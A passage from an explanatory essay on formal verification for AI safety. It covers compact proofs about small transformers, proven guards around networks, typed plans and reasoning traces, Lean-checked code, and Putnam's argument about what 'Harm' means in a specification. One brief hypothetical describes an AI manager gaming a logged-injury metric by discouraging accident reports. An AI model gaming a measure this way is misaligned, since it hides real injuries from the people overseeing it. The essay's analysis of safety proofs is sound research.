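4. They assume that some specification language with good tools can express what they care about, such as an AI that never deceives anyone.

The second point seems too strong for a proof that a small kernel has checked, provided that people have read and correctly understood the statement it proves. The other three are harder to dismiss, but they matter much less for a sorting routine than for an AI's values, because a sorting routine has a short specification that is very close to what its users want.

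An engineer who worked on software for autonomous cars made a similar point in the comments. The engineer thought nobody could prove much about a competitive network with billions of weights, but that the code around it consists of thousands of separate functions. People could prove that each function doesn't leak memory, finishes within a fixed time, or handles every possible input, or that an optimised version gives the same outputs as the original. Dougherty agreed, and recommended treating learned components as an attack surface that designers should shrink.

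By 2025 this had become Dougherty's main position. Dougherty still considers it hopeless to specify human values, but thinks specifications work well for pure functions, whose output depends only on their input and which change nothing else. A proof about such a function closes the specification-implementation gap but leaves open the world-specification gap and side channels, physical routes that the specification ignores, such as the time or electricity a computation uses. Dougherty therefore recommends proofs as one layer of defence among several. The code most worth proving correct would be infrastructure that people would depend on if an AI misbehaved, such as SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. Steve Omohundro, who wants machines to demand proofs before they act, told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the world-specification gap.

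### What it costs to prove something about a small transformer

Dougherty argues against proofs about networks mainly because of how much work they take, and the main evidence comes from one project. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can prove more about a network with less computation if they first work out how it does its task. The team wanted a guarantee about all inputs together, whereas bound propagation usually covers a small region around one input.

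Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. A computer can try all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) possible inputs, which counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy. But with 20 numbers instead of four, the computer would have to run the network about 10<sup>36</sup> times.

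A compact proof replaces most of these runs with reasoning. It consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is at least b for any weights. The argument is short and covers every network of this design, so the proof's length depends almost entirely on how many operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote the program in PyTorch and the argument on paper, without a proof assistant.

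The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as 37. Attention also takes a weighted average of what each number contributes, which makes a first shortcut possible. Take the input (5, 17, 40, 23). If the network outputs 40 for (5, 5, 40, 23), (17, 17, 40, 23) and a few similar inputs that contain 5 or 17 but not both, then it must also output 40 for the original input. The program therefore needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but lowers the accuracy it guarantees to 95.3 per cent.

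Checking pairs of numbers instead of triples shortens the proof further, but the program must then treat every number well below the largest as if it were the worst case among them. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this idea, for a total of 102 strategies including the two longer proofs.

| What the program does | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
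| Runs every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Considers at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Considers pairs | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Considers pairs, with a simplified attention pattern | 2<sup>22</sup> | 67.5% | 2<sup>12</sup> |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2<sup>21</sup> | 31.6% | 2<sup>12</sup> |

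The last column measures understanding by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the proof's picture of its structure is right. Shorter proofs generally left fewer free parameters, so they relied on more understanding. But the picture was never quite accurate, and the proof has to assume that every part it leaves out does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the picture more closely. Understanding could also improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The researchers knew that some quantities hardly vary, so they split them into an average and a small remainder, which raised the guarantee for pairs from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

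The greatest obstacle was noise. Suppose that a calculation contains 100 small errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum will typically be about 0.1, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately. The real error stayed small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

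### Is this a negative result?

Dougherty regards the project as the last real chance to verify neural networks before AI becomes very powerful. The computation it required scaled only slightly better than cubically for a toy task and a toy network, and Dougherty thinks this rules out anything similar for the best current models.

The strongest reason for this conclusion is that the shortcuts depend on the task and on having one layer of attention. A language model would need different shortcuts, and nobody knows whether they exist. The exponent alone is a weaker reason. Dougherty describes the computation required as a function of the network's width, but the cubic term in the paper is the size of the vocabulary, which is 64 here. A vocabulary of 100,000 would give 10<sup>15</sup> triples, which a large computer could handle.

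The guarantees are also too weak for safety. Even with a guarantee of 95.3 per cent, the network might fail on almost 790,000 of the 17 million inputs, and those failures could include a rare catastrophic action.

Jason Gross, who leads the project, largely agrees about deployed models. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), he did not expect compact proofs about them unless developers changed the models to make proofs easier. He saw no fundamental obstacle if they did, though he expected a lot of difficult work. The project began as an attempt to obtain proofs but became mainly a way to grade explanations of networks, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. Hatfield-Dodds, who would rather see developers do threat modelling, also calls model weights intractable, because even a model with a few billion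 parameters is far too large for today's verification tools.

Later projects have made progress on parts that the first one avoided, such as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of simple units that make up much of an ordinary transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They found that the layer approximates an integral. Each unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total is largest for the right answer. Mathematicians know how to limit the error of such approximations, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of weights.

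In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees for whole networks. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each network, their program builds an idealised version that follows their explanation exactly. This version is so symmetrical that a single run is enough to calculate how far the right answer scores above every other answer for all 14,400 inputs. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the differences can add up to at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer.

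The method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks did work differently from their explanation. An explanation that other researchers had published earlier gave no guarantee for any of the networks.

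In all these projects, people had to devise a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to avoid this. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of features, ideally only a few at a time. If the description were perfect, a program could read the model's answers from it. Since it is not, the program has to carry the error through the model:

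error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error could grow 59,049-fold. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. The researchers could train crosscoders in which one feature dominates each unit, at a modest cost in accuracy, but this has not yet produced a useful guarantee for the whole model.

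*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead alters the model, replacing some attention heads with short programs in a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It then verifies, for 1,280 prompts, a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. Running the network on all of these prompts would be easy, so the proof gives a precise account of how the circuit works but doesn't cover more cases than testing could. Two years of further work have made compact proofs better at testing explanations but have not brought a guarantee for a deployed language model much closer.

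### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems can now write many proofs that used to take experts years. Whether this undermines the argument that proofs about networks take too long depends on whether the argument is about finding proofs or checking them. Gross distinguishes the two, and a compact proof is one that is quick to check. The months that people spend studying the network don't count towards the proof's length.

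For ordinary software, finding the proof was the main expense. Gross told Filan that engineers have typically needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. Linux has about 30 million lines of code, so a full proof might run to three billion lines. No team of experts could write that, but an AI might if somebody paid for the computation. Gross thought in early 2025 that AI models were good enough at reasoning and that the remaining difficulties were mostly engineering. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries suggest that he was right. They also weaken Dougherty's third objection, because a company no longer has to choose between hiring proof engineers and keeping up with its competitors.

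Checking can still take too long in some proof assistants, because the time grows much faster than the size of the program. Gross calculated in his doctoral thesis that one proof would have taken more than 4 million years. He blames the proof assistants more than the mathematics. He estimates that at most two performance engineers have worked on Rocq in its roughly 40 years, so there should be plenty of easy improvements.

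Better search helps with a trained network only if a short proof exists. An AI might well notice structure that people have missed, and Gross likes compact proofs as a target for such an AI because an explanation that merely sounds convincing would not score well. But if a network's errors cancel through millions of coincidences, even the shortest proof may be little better than running the network on every input. Making proofs easier to produce therefore greatly strengthens Dougherty's case for verifying ordinary code but does little to weaken the case against proofs about large networks.

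A proof about ordinary code can also rule out far more than violations of the property being proved. Gross's example is a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Few people worry about unwanted printing, but an attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could also make it print, so the proof would rule out all such attacks. Showing that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out, since an attack might be one of the rare cases.

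### A speed limit for any network

Suppose that a network f looks at a camera image x and proposes a speed in metres per second. A line of ordinary code then sends the motor the command

min(f(x), 30).

The theorem is

∀ f, ∀ x, min(f(x), 30) ≤ 30.

The smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them, so a proof assistant accepts the claim in one step. The proof treats f as an arbitrary function and never refers to its weights, so it holds for a network of any size, and still holds after the developers retrain the network or an attacker replaces it. By contrast, the proof about the water heater depended on the formula max(0, 60 − x), so changing the formula would have required a new proof.

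The theorem does not show that the car will drive safely. Thirty metres per second is normal on a motorway but deadly outside a school. The car might go faster than the command on a steep hill, or the network might steer it into a wall at 10 metres per second. A network that always proposes 0 meets the specification, even if it stops the car in the fast lane. So does one that proposes −100, which some motors might treat as a command to reverse at high speed. Every function in Lean returns a value, but a real network might crash or return one too late. The surrounding code therefore needs a deadline and a default command, and engineers can prove theorems about those as well.

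Engineers can make the limit more useful by letting it depend on the distance d, in metres, to the nearest obstacle ahead. With the reaction time and brakes of the self-driving car in the motorway example, a car needs v/2 + v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. Setting this equal to d and solving for v gives the highest speed from which it can stop in time, so the new command is

max(0, min(f(x), 30, √(9 + 12d) − 3)).

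The car may go at 30 metres per second with 90 metres of clear road and at about 17 metres per second with 34 metres, and it must stop when there is none. The engineers can now prove that the commanded speed leaves enough room to brake, whichever network is used. But the theorem relies on a small model of the world, whose premises can fail, for example on ice.

The theorem also assumes that d is accurate. A radar with ordinary software might measure it well enough. But if a second network estimates d from the camera image, the proof only guarantees that the car can stop before it reaches the obstacle's estimated position. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the limit doesn't protect them. Code around a model can restrict its actions, but needs another source of information to correct for things the model fails to detect.

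What this approach can achieve therefore depends on how much of a task people can move out of the network. Filan pointed out to Gross that aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, presumably because nobody has written a program that does these jobs as well. Perhaps some important systems will likewise need a large network that nobody can prove much about. Gross accepted that this might happen, but he would still begin by asking an AI to write a smaller, simpler program for the task, or to rebuild the network's method as code that is easier to verify. He thought it made much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself.

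### Plans as programs

Such a check can also apply to a whole sequence of actions, as in automated planning. In 2019 Schwaab and colleagues published a system written in Agda in which a plan is a program and its type is the planning problem. A separate planner searches for the plan, but users don't have to trust that planner because an invalid plan will not type-check.

Schwaab and colleagues give each action a type of the form M ⇝ N, where M lists the facts the action requires and N the facts it changes. For example, a robot can pick up block b from the table only if its hand is empty, b is on the table, and nothing is on top of b. Afterwards the robot holds b, its hand is no longer empty, and b is no longer on the table. Nobody has to state separately that block c stays where it was.

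Suppose the robot has to stack a on b and b on c, and a planner proposes starting with a. Picking up a and putting it on b is allowed. The next step is to pick up b, which requires that nothing is on top of b. The list now records that a is there, so the type checker rejects the plan at this step. If the plan starts with b instead, every step passes and the final list contains both goals.

The time needed to check a plan depends on the plan and the list of facts, not on how the planner found it. A language model with a trillion parameters could replace the planner without making the check harder. Agda has also checked proofs about the method itself, so users do not have to take it on trust.

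Users still have to trust the description of each action. The system is a prototype, and its language has no "or", so each action must have one definite result and can't be described as either lifting the block or dropping it. This limit suits software better than robots, since a command to rename a file or change a setting is much more predictable than a gripper.

### Typed reasoning traces

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a program can check some of that too. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with GPT-5 on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of word problems at school level. In one problem, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and another 67 single ones. The model writes each step as an operation with types and units:

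- 6 × 20 = 120 [count]
- 120 + 67 = 187 [count]

A checker connects the steps into a graph and tests whether each operation has the inputs it needs, whether the units are compatible (a step can't add dollars to raspberries, for example), and whether a path leads from the numbers in the problem to the answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and the system takes a vote among the attempts that pass. If none pass, it gives no answer.

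On 199 problems, the more lenient version of this test produced the right answer 69.8 per cent of the time and the stricter version 54.3 per cent. The lenient version accepted at least one attempt for 140 problems and was right on 139 of them. Of the individual attempts, 91.6 per cent of those that passed the strict test were right, compared with 42.4 per cent of those that failed, so the test is a good filter. The comparison with a baseline of 19.6 per cent is less informative, because in the baseline the model gave only its answer, and some of the improvement probably comes from writing out the steps.

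Perrier bases the method on the Curry-Howard correspondence, but a passing trace does not prove that the answer is right. Even the strict test accepts a trace if 80 per cent of its steps have valid inputs. More importantly, the types do not express the question. A model that added all three numbers and answered 93 would satisfy the unit rules, because all three are counts, and its trace would still contain a path from the problem to the answer. In the Agda system, the type contains the goal, so a plan that reaches a different arrangement of blocks cannot pass. Doing the same for the raspberry problem would require someone to translate it into a formula, and that translation could be wrong.

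Perrier also notes that the written steps may not be what produced the model's answer. This matters little for checking outputs, since a correct derivation is correct however the model came up with it, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes to learn from the steps what the model is doing.

### Workflows that end in a Lean check

Lean is much stricter, since its kernel rejects a proof if a single step fails. In several AI systems, a language model plans a proof in English and writes it in Lean, Lean reports where the proof fails, and the model repairs it and tries again. Perrier describes two examples from 2025, Prover-Agent and MA-LoT. MA-LoT achieved the best results at the time on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to check its proofs when it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gross told Filan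 that AlphaProof's developers needed a proof assistant because models were not yet good enough at spotting errors in each other's mathematics, so training on their judgements would not have taught a model to write correct proofs.

The same loop can check software that an AI agent writes, if there is a specification. Sometimes the old version of a program can serve as one. Gross proposed a tool for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. After each refactoring, the tool would prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one.

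Suppose a function adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and an agent replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The theorem is that both return the same result for every n. For ordinary whole numbers, Lean can prove this by induction. But if the program uses Java's `int` type, the theorem is false. When n reaches 46,341, the product n(n + 1) is too large for that type and the formula returns a negative number, while the loop keeps working up to 65,535. Tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 would all have passed. An agent required to supply a proof could not have done so until it fixed the formula or limited n.

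Nobody has to write a new specification for this, which removes one of the main burdens of verification. But a new program proved to match the old one also repeats its mistakes. If the old function should have stopped at n − 1 instead of n, the new one will return the same wrong totals.

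## What a proof guarantees when some of its terms have no fixed meaning

A proof can be valid even if nobody has decided what some of its symbols stand for. When a checker accepts it, the conclusion is true under every reading of those symbols that makes the premises true. Uninterpreted terms, which have axioms but no definition, therefore don't weaken the reasoning in a safety proof, but they can make it hard to tell whether the premises are true. Sometimes a proof is more useful because one of its symbols could mean anything.

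### A proof about every function

Suppose that f is a function and that

- f(f(a)) = a
- f(f(f(a))) = a

If f(f(a)) = a and f(f(f(a))) = a, then f(a) = a, because applying f to both sides of the first equation gives f(f(f(a))) = f(a).

The argument uses nothing about f except that equal inputs give equal outputs. For example, f could be a network with a billion weights that retouches photographs. If retouching a certain photograph twice gives back the original, and so does retouching it three times, then retouching it once leaves it unchanged. Anyone can test the premises by running the network three times, without looking at its weights. For a similar reason, the speed limit on a self-driving car held for every network.

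The argument requires the network to be a function. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question, so the argument fails for it unless the random numbers count as part of the input.

SMT solvers, which search for values that make a formula true, reason in this way all the time. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, part of a guide to the solver Z3, explains that such symbols allow any interpretation that fits the constraints on them. The University of Washington's *Congruence Closure* shows how a solver handles a slightly harder case, in which applying f to a three times gives a, and so does applying it five times. Write f³(a) for three applications, and so on. The solver puts a, f(a), f²(a), f³(a), f⁴(a) and f⁵(a) into separate groups and merges two groups whenever their members must be equal:

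1. f³(a) = a, so f⁴(a) = f(a) and f⁵(a) = f²(a).
2. f⁵(a) = a, so f²(a) = a as well.
3. Applying f once more gives f³(a) = f(a), so f(a) = a.

All six terms are now in one group, including a and f(a). If a user also requires that f(a) differ from a, the solver reports a contradiction. It does this without testing particular functions, of which there are infinitely many.

If f is applied two and four times instead of three and five, the conclusion no longer follows, because f might swap a with another object b. The solver would then return a counterexample consisting of two abstract values and a function that swaps them.

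### Spurious counterexamples

Engineers also use uninterpreted functions in place of operations whose meaning everybody knows. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Equality Logic and Uninterpreted Functions*, compare two short C programs that cube a number x. One starts with x and multiplies it by x twice in a loop. The other calculates (x·x)·x. Solvers find the multiplication of 64-bit numbers notoriously hard, so the engineer replaces it with an uninterpreted function G. Both programs now return G(G(x, x), x), so they agree whatever G is, and therefore they agree when G is multiplication. If φ is the original claim and φ<sup>UF</sup> is the claim with uninterpreted functions in it, the general rule is

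if ⊨ φ<sup>UF</sup>, then ⊨ φ,

where ⊨ means that a formula is true under every interpretation.

Two programs can be equivalent even when the proof fails. Suppose one calculates (x·x)·x and the other calculates x·(x·x). With G in place of multiplication, the solver compares G(G(x, x), x) with G(x, G(x, x)), and these can differ. If G is subtraction and x is 8, the results are −8 and 8. This counterexample is spurious because both programs multiply. Kroening and Strichman's procedure therefore returns "don't know" when the proof fails.

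The engineer can repair this by adding the premise that G(x, y) = G(y, x), which is true of multiplication and is enough to complete the proof. Kroening and Strichman describe a loop that adds such constraints step by step and restores real multiplication if nothing simpler works. Each constraint rules out more irrelevant readings of G but usually increases the solver's work.

Ignoring what multiplication means can therefore prevent the engineer from proving something true, but it can't lead to a proof of something false as long as every premise about G is true of multiplication. Those premises are easy to confirm, since any textbook states that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Premises about harm are much harder to confirm.

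### Harm in a warehouse

Suppose that a warehouse robot carries out only approved actions, and that its specification includes the axiom

∀ x, Approved x → ¬Harm (effect x).

In words, every approved action has an effect that is not Harm. Action b is approved. Applying the axiom to b gives "if b is approved, then its effect is not Harm", and b is approved, so

¬Harm (effect b).

If the axiom is named `rule` in Lean and the approval of b is named `ok`, the whole proof is `rule b ok`.

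Now suppose that the robot has two approved actions. When it does a, it moves an empty trolley and a warning light comes on. When it does b, it moves a shelf, which bruises a worker's arm, and nobody enters the accident in the log. Whether the axiom is true depends on what "Harm" means:

| Meaning of "Harm" | Axiom | Conclusion about b |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody suffers an injury | False | False |
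| The log contains an injury | True | True |
| A warning light comes on | False | True |
| Nothing counts as Harm | True | True |

Lean accepts the same proof in every row. The proof rules out only one combination, a true axiom with a false conclusion. It establishes only that if no approved action has an effect that is Harm, and b is approved, then the effect of b is not Harm. An engineer can make this explicit by stating the theorem "for every property Harm" and turning the axiom into a hypothesis. The new theorem is certainly true and depends on no special axioms, but proving it does not make the worker's arm any safer.

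The owner presumably meant injuries, and under that reading the axiom is false. Somebody had to look at the worker's arm to find this out. Deduction could not have replaced that observation, just as in Fetzer's argument about physical machines.

This particular proof is also weak because its conclusion is just one instance of the axiom, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the axiom too. A better proof would use "Harm" only in a premise that people can assess separately. For the water tank in the earlier examples, it could be

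∀ e, (the water in e stays below 50 degrees) → ¬Harm e.

Proving that the policy keeps the water below 50 degrees takes real work, but the proof doesn't use the term "harm". That term is still undefined, and it appears only in the premise that water below 50 degrees does no harm, which a doctor can judge. A doctor would reject this premise, because water at 49 degrees can burn skin within minutes, and the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease grow well in lukewarm tanks. The engineers would then have to write a better premise.

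Such a premise can omit some harmless things, as long as everything it lists is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues call safety conditions of this kind "conservative", because they are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They are also easier to write for a vague word such as "harm", since an engineer can leave out anything near the borderline.

### Whether more axioms would settle the meaning

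Some unwanted readings are easy to exclude. For example, an axiom that at least one effect is Harm rules out the last row of the table. But results in logic show that axioms often can't exclude every unwanted reading, however many we add, and several philosophers have argued that axioms alone never can.

Suppose a specification requires the robot to stop eventually, meaning that it has stopped by step n for some number n. Add the axioms that it is still running at step 0, at step 1, at step 2 and so on. With ordinary numbers, these can't all be true. Yet nobody can derive a contradiction from them, because a derivation uses only finitely many axioms. If it uses those up to step 1,000, a robot that stops at step 1,001 makes all of them true. First-order logic is complete, so any axioms that don't lead to a contradiction have a model. There is therefore a model, which logicians call non-standard,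 in which the robot stops at a "number" larger than every ordinary number. The same reasoning applies to any consistent first-order theory that contains arithmetic, so such a theory does not determine its models even up to isomorphism (a relabelling of the objects), as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* notes.

Axioms also fail to fix how many objects there are. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, a first-order theory that has a model has one with a countable domain, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (Suber, *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem*). In 1922 the logician Thoralf Skolem pointed out an odd consequence for set theory. Its axioms imply that nobody can number the real numbers in this way, yet they have a model that contains only countably many things. *Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) explains why this is not a contradiction.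 A numbering of the model's "real numbers" exists, but it lies outside the model, so the sentence "there is no such numbering" is true in the model. By an upward version of the theorem, a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size.

These results have little effect on most safety proofs, because a controller with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, and first-order axioms can determine a finite structure up to isomorphism. The axioms still allow the structure's elements to be relabeled, and that is enough for an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which therefore applies to finite structures too.

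Suppose that the warehouse has only two possible effects, a quiet shift and a broken arm, and that action c, which is not approved, breaks an arm. Now exchange the two effects throughout the interpretation:

| | Intended reading | Exchanged reading |
|---|---|---|
| "effect a" stands for | the quiet shift | the broken arm |
| "effect c" stands for | the broken arm | the quiet shift |
| "Harm" applies to | the broken arm | the quiet shift |
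| "The effect of a is not Harm" | True | True |
| "The effect of c is Harm" | True | True |

The names and the predicate change together, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Any added axiom that excludes the exchanged reading also excludes the intended one. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives a version for English, in which "cat" applies to cherries and the other words change to match.

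Putnam used a larger argument of this kind against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that even an ideal theory might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* lays out the steps. The argument starts with a consistent theory that passes every test anyone could think of and correctly implies that there are infinitely many things. The theory has a model by the completeness theorem, and it has one with exactly as many objects as the world by the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. We can then pair each object in that model with a thing in the world and let each predicate apply to the matching things. The theory is true under this reading, so anyone who thinks it could still be false has to explain what is wrong with the reading.

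Measurements don't obviously help fix what the terms mean. Putnam proved that, for any countable collection of real numbers, set theory has a model that contains the whole collection and in which an axiom Kurt Gödel believed to be false is true. That collection could include the result of every measurement.

### Structure and symbols

Lewis (1984) acknowledges in *Putnam's Paradox* that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument in 1928. Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who thought that relations among our experiences mirror relations among things in the external world, so that we know the structure of that world but not what its contents are like. Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about the world. If all we know is that some relation arranges things in a certain pattern, we know only that there are enough things, because with enough things such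 a relation always exists. For example, any three people can be put in some order, such as alphabetical order by name.

The objection applies directly to a specification in which "Harm" means no more than its axioms. Replace the word with "some property", and the specification becomes:

there is some property that the effect of an unapproved action has and no approved action's effect has.

This is true whenever an unapproved action has an effect that no approved action shares, because the property can be "not the effect of any approved action". The sentence would then be true even in a warehouse where every approved action injured someone.

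Definitions don't help if they only lead to more undefined words. A specification might define harm as a loss of welfare and welfare as the satisfaction of interests, much as a dictionary in an unknown language explains each word with others that the reader doesn't know. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols get their meaning. *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) traces the problem to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who shuffles Chinese characters without understanding them. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect to something that isn't a symbol, such as what an agent perceives. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm in terms of utilities faces the same problem, since somebody has to connect the utilities to people's lives.

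Harnad's problem concerns systems that use symbols, and a proof checker can do its job without understanding any. The people who read the theorem already know what an injury is. A robot that has to stop when somebody gets hurt, however, needs a physical way to detect injuries. Similarly, Quigley and Maynard conclude that interpretations in logic build the meanings of sentences exactly from the meanings of their parts, but that an outside analyst assigns the meanings and nothing in the system's own history gives its symbols the right ones.

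### Replies to Putnam

Many philosophers have replied that "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". The word "causes" also needs an interpretation, and a thorough enough swap of what words refer to will give it one that makes the causal theory true while "cat" still refers to cherries.

Lewis thought this answer confused a constraint with a description of it. The causal theorist requires a reading to conform to the causal connection itself, not just to make "cats cause our use of the word" come out true. Suppose an engineer types the axiom "t is the temperature of the water" into a file. Somebody can reinterpret every word of it. But if the engineer connects a thermometer to the controller, the number the controller receives depends on the water, however anyone interprets the file.

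This seems right, but a causal connection can also favour the wrong reading. If the symbol "Harm" gets its values from the accident log, an injury affects it only when somebody logs it. The connection therefore fits the reading "logged injury" at least as well as the reading "injury".

Lewis preferred the constraint that some classes of things are better candidates for a word to refer to than others, because their members really are alike. The class of all silver things is a good candidate. An object made up of the coffee in a cup, a sparrow and a shoe is a poor one, although people can still refer to it. This constraint counts against readings that scramble the whole language at once, but it does little to decide between "injury" and "logged injury", since both are ordinary classes.

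Another idea in Lewis's paper, more useful for specifications, is that a new term can get its reference from words that already have meaning. For example, a detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If two people fit that description equally well, the name is ambiguous between them, but that gives us no reason to think it might refer to a cherry. Putnam's argument depends on treating every word as undefined at once.

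Like the detective, someone who writes a warehouse specification already knows what "worker", "arm" and "log" mean. If "effect c" has to stand for what action c causes, and "broken arm" for broken arms, the axiom "a broken arm is Harm" excludes the exchanged reading. The remaining readings mostly agree, and an axiom such as "an injury is Harm whether or not anyone logs it" can exclude some of those too. Adding axioms therefore helps as long as they contain words that already have a meaning.

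van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, a reply to Lewis with the same title, argues that nobody needs a theory of natural classes to escape the paradox. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify Putnam's strange reading either. If we can describe them, we can also recognise the reading as wrong, because it doesn't assign cats to "cat". One example is a theory whose only special term is "water" and whose axioms require at least one thing that is water, at least two, at least three, and so on without end. In an infinite world, some reading makes all of this true. But if there are only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water consists of them, the theory is false when "water" means water.

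van Fraassen accepts that Putnam's conclusion holds for a language that we know only from outside, like anthropologists who have nothing but recordings of an unknown tribe. A specification can be in either position. Its authors use "Harm" as a word of their own language. A reader who receives the file with every name replaced by P1, P2 and so on has only the pattern of the axioms, and can't tell whether they concern injuries or cherries.

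If Putnam's argument showed that words have no definite reference, it would apply just as much to a crash-test report or a doctor's diagnosis, so it gives no special reason to distrust proofs. The practical danger is that two groups read the same file differently. Zaccarini and Masolo, in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, point out that people can share a theory, and even agree on which of its sentences are true, while having different things in mind. A regulator thinking of all injuries and an owner thinking of only logged ones could both sign the warehouse specification, and they might not notice the disagreement until an unlogged accident came to light.

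Zaccarini and Masolo also describe two people who cooperate without sharing meanings. Whenever it is about to rain, one announces that Zeus is in a bad mood. The other doesn't believe in gods but learns to treat the announcement as a forecast. It is useful because it reliably precedes rain, whatever the speaker means by it. A specification can use a symbol in the same way if something reliably ties the symbol to events.

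### Defined terms and loaded words

Many terms in a proof about a neural network are completely defined. A matrix, for example, is a function that takes a row and a column and returns a number. Similarly, a reader can replace relu(z) with max(0, z) everywhere without changing what the theorem means. Any correct interpretation of the numbers and the maximum also gives relu the correct meaning, so these terms raise none of the problems that "Harm" does.

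Words such as "harm" and "consent" have no agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody has been harmed. An engineer who needs such a word in a proof can leave it undefined and add axioms about it, or give it a definition that is only roughly right.

Defining a term instead of stating an axiom about it makes a proof look stronger, but it may hide a premise. Suppose a hospital's AI system must never schedule an operation without consent. The engineers could leave "Consent" undefined and add the axiom that a patient who has signed the form has consented. Lean would then list this axiom among those the theorem depends on. Or they could define "Consent" as a signature on the form, and no such axiom would appear in the list. Both versions treat a patient who signed under heavy sedation as having consented.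 A reviewer can see this assumption in the axiom and reject it, but would catch it in the definition only by noticing that a familiar word has an unusual meaning.

A measurable substitute may also become unreliable once an AI system optimises it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In an ordinary warehouse, the number of logged injuries probably reflects how many people get hurt fairly well. An AI manager that has to keep logged injuries at zero might find that discouraging reports with a 12-page accident form works better than slowing the robots. A proof that no approved action leads to a logged injury would then still be correct, even if people were getting hurt.

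A better substitute can be hard to find, for example when the requirement is that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so defining harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would need a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs.

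### Neural networks as predicates

If nobody can write a definition of harm, developers could train a network to recognise it. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of safety specifications, Level 4 is a specification in logic that uses "(uninterpreted) neural components" to connect human concepts with physical states. For the warehouse, a network H could give each effect a score between 0 and 1, and the specification could require

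∀ x, Approved x → H (effect x) < 0.5.

The trained weights of H fix its score for every input, so H is as well defined as relu. If the verifier uses those weights, a solver can't choose another function in place of H, so "uninterpreted" can't have its usual logical sense here. H does lack an explanation, in terms people understand, of what makes its score go up or down.

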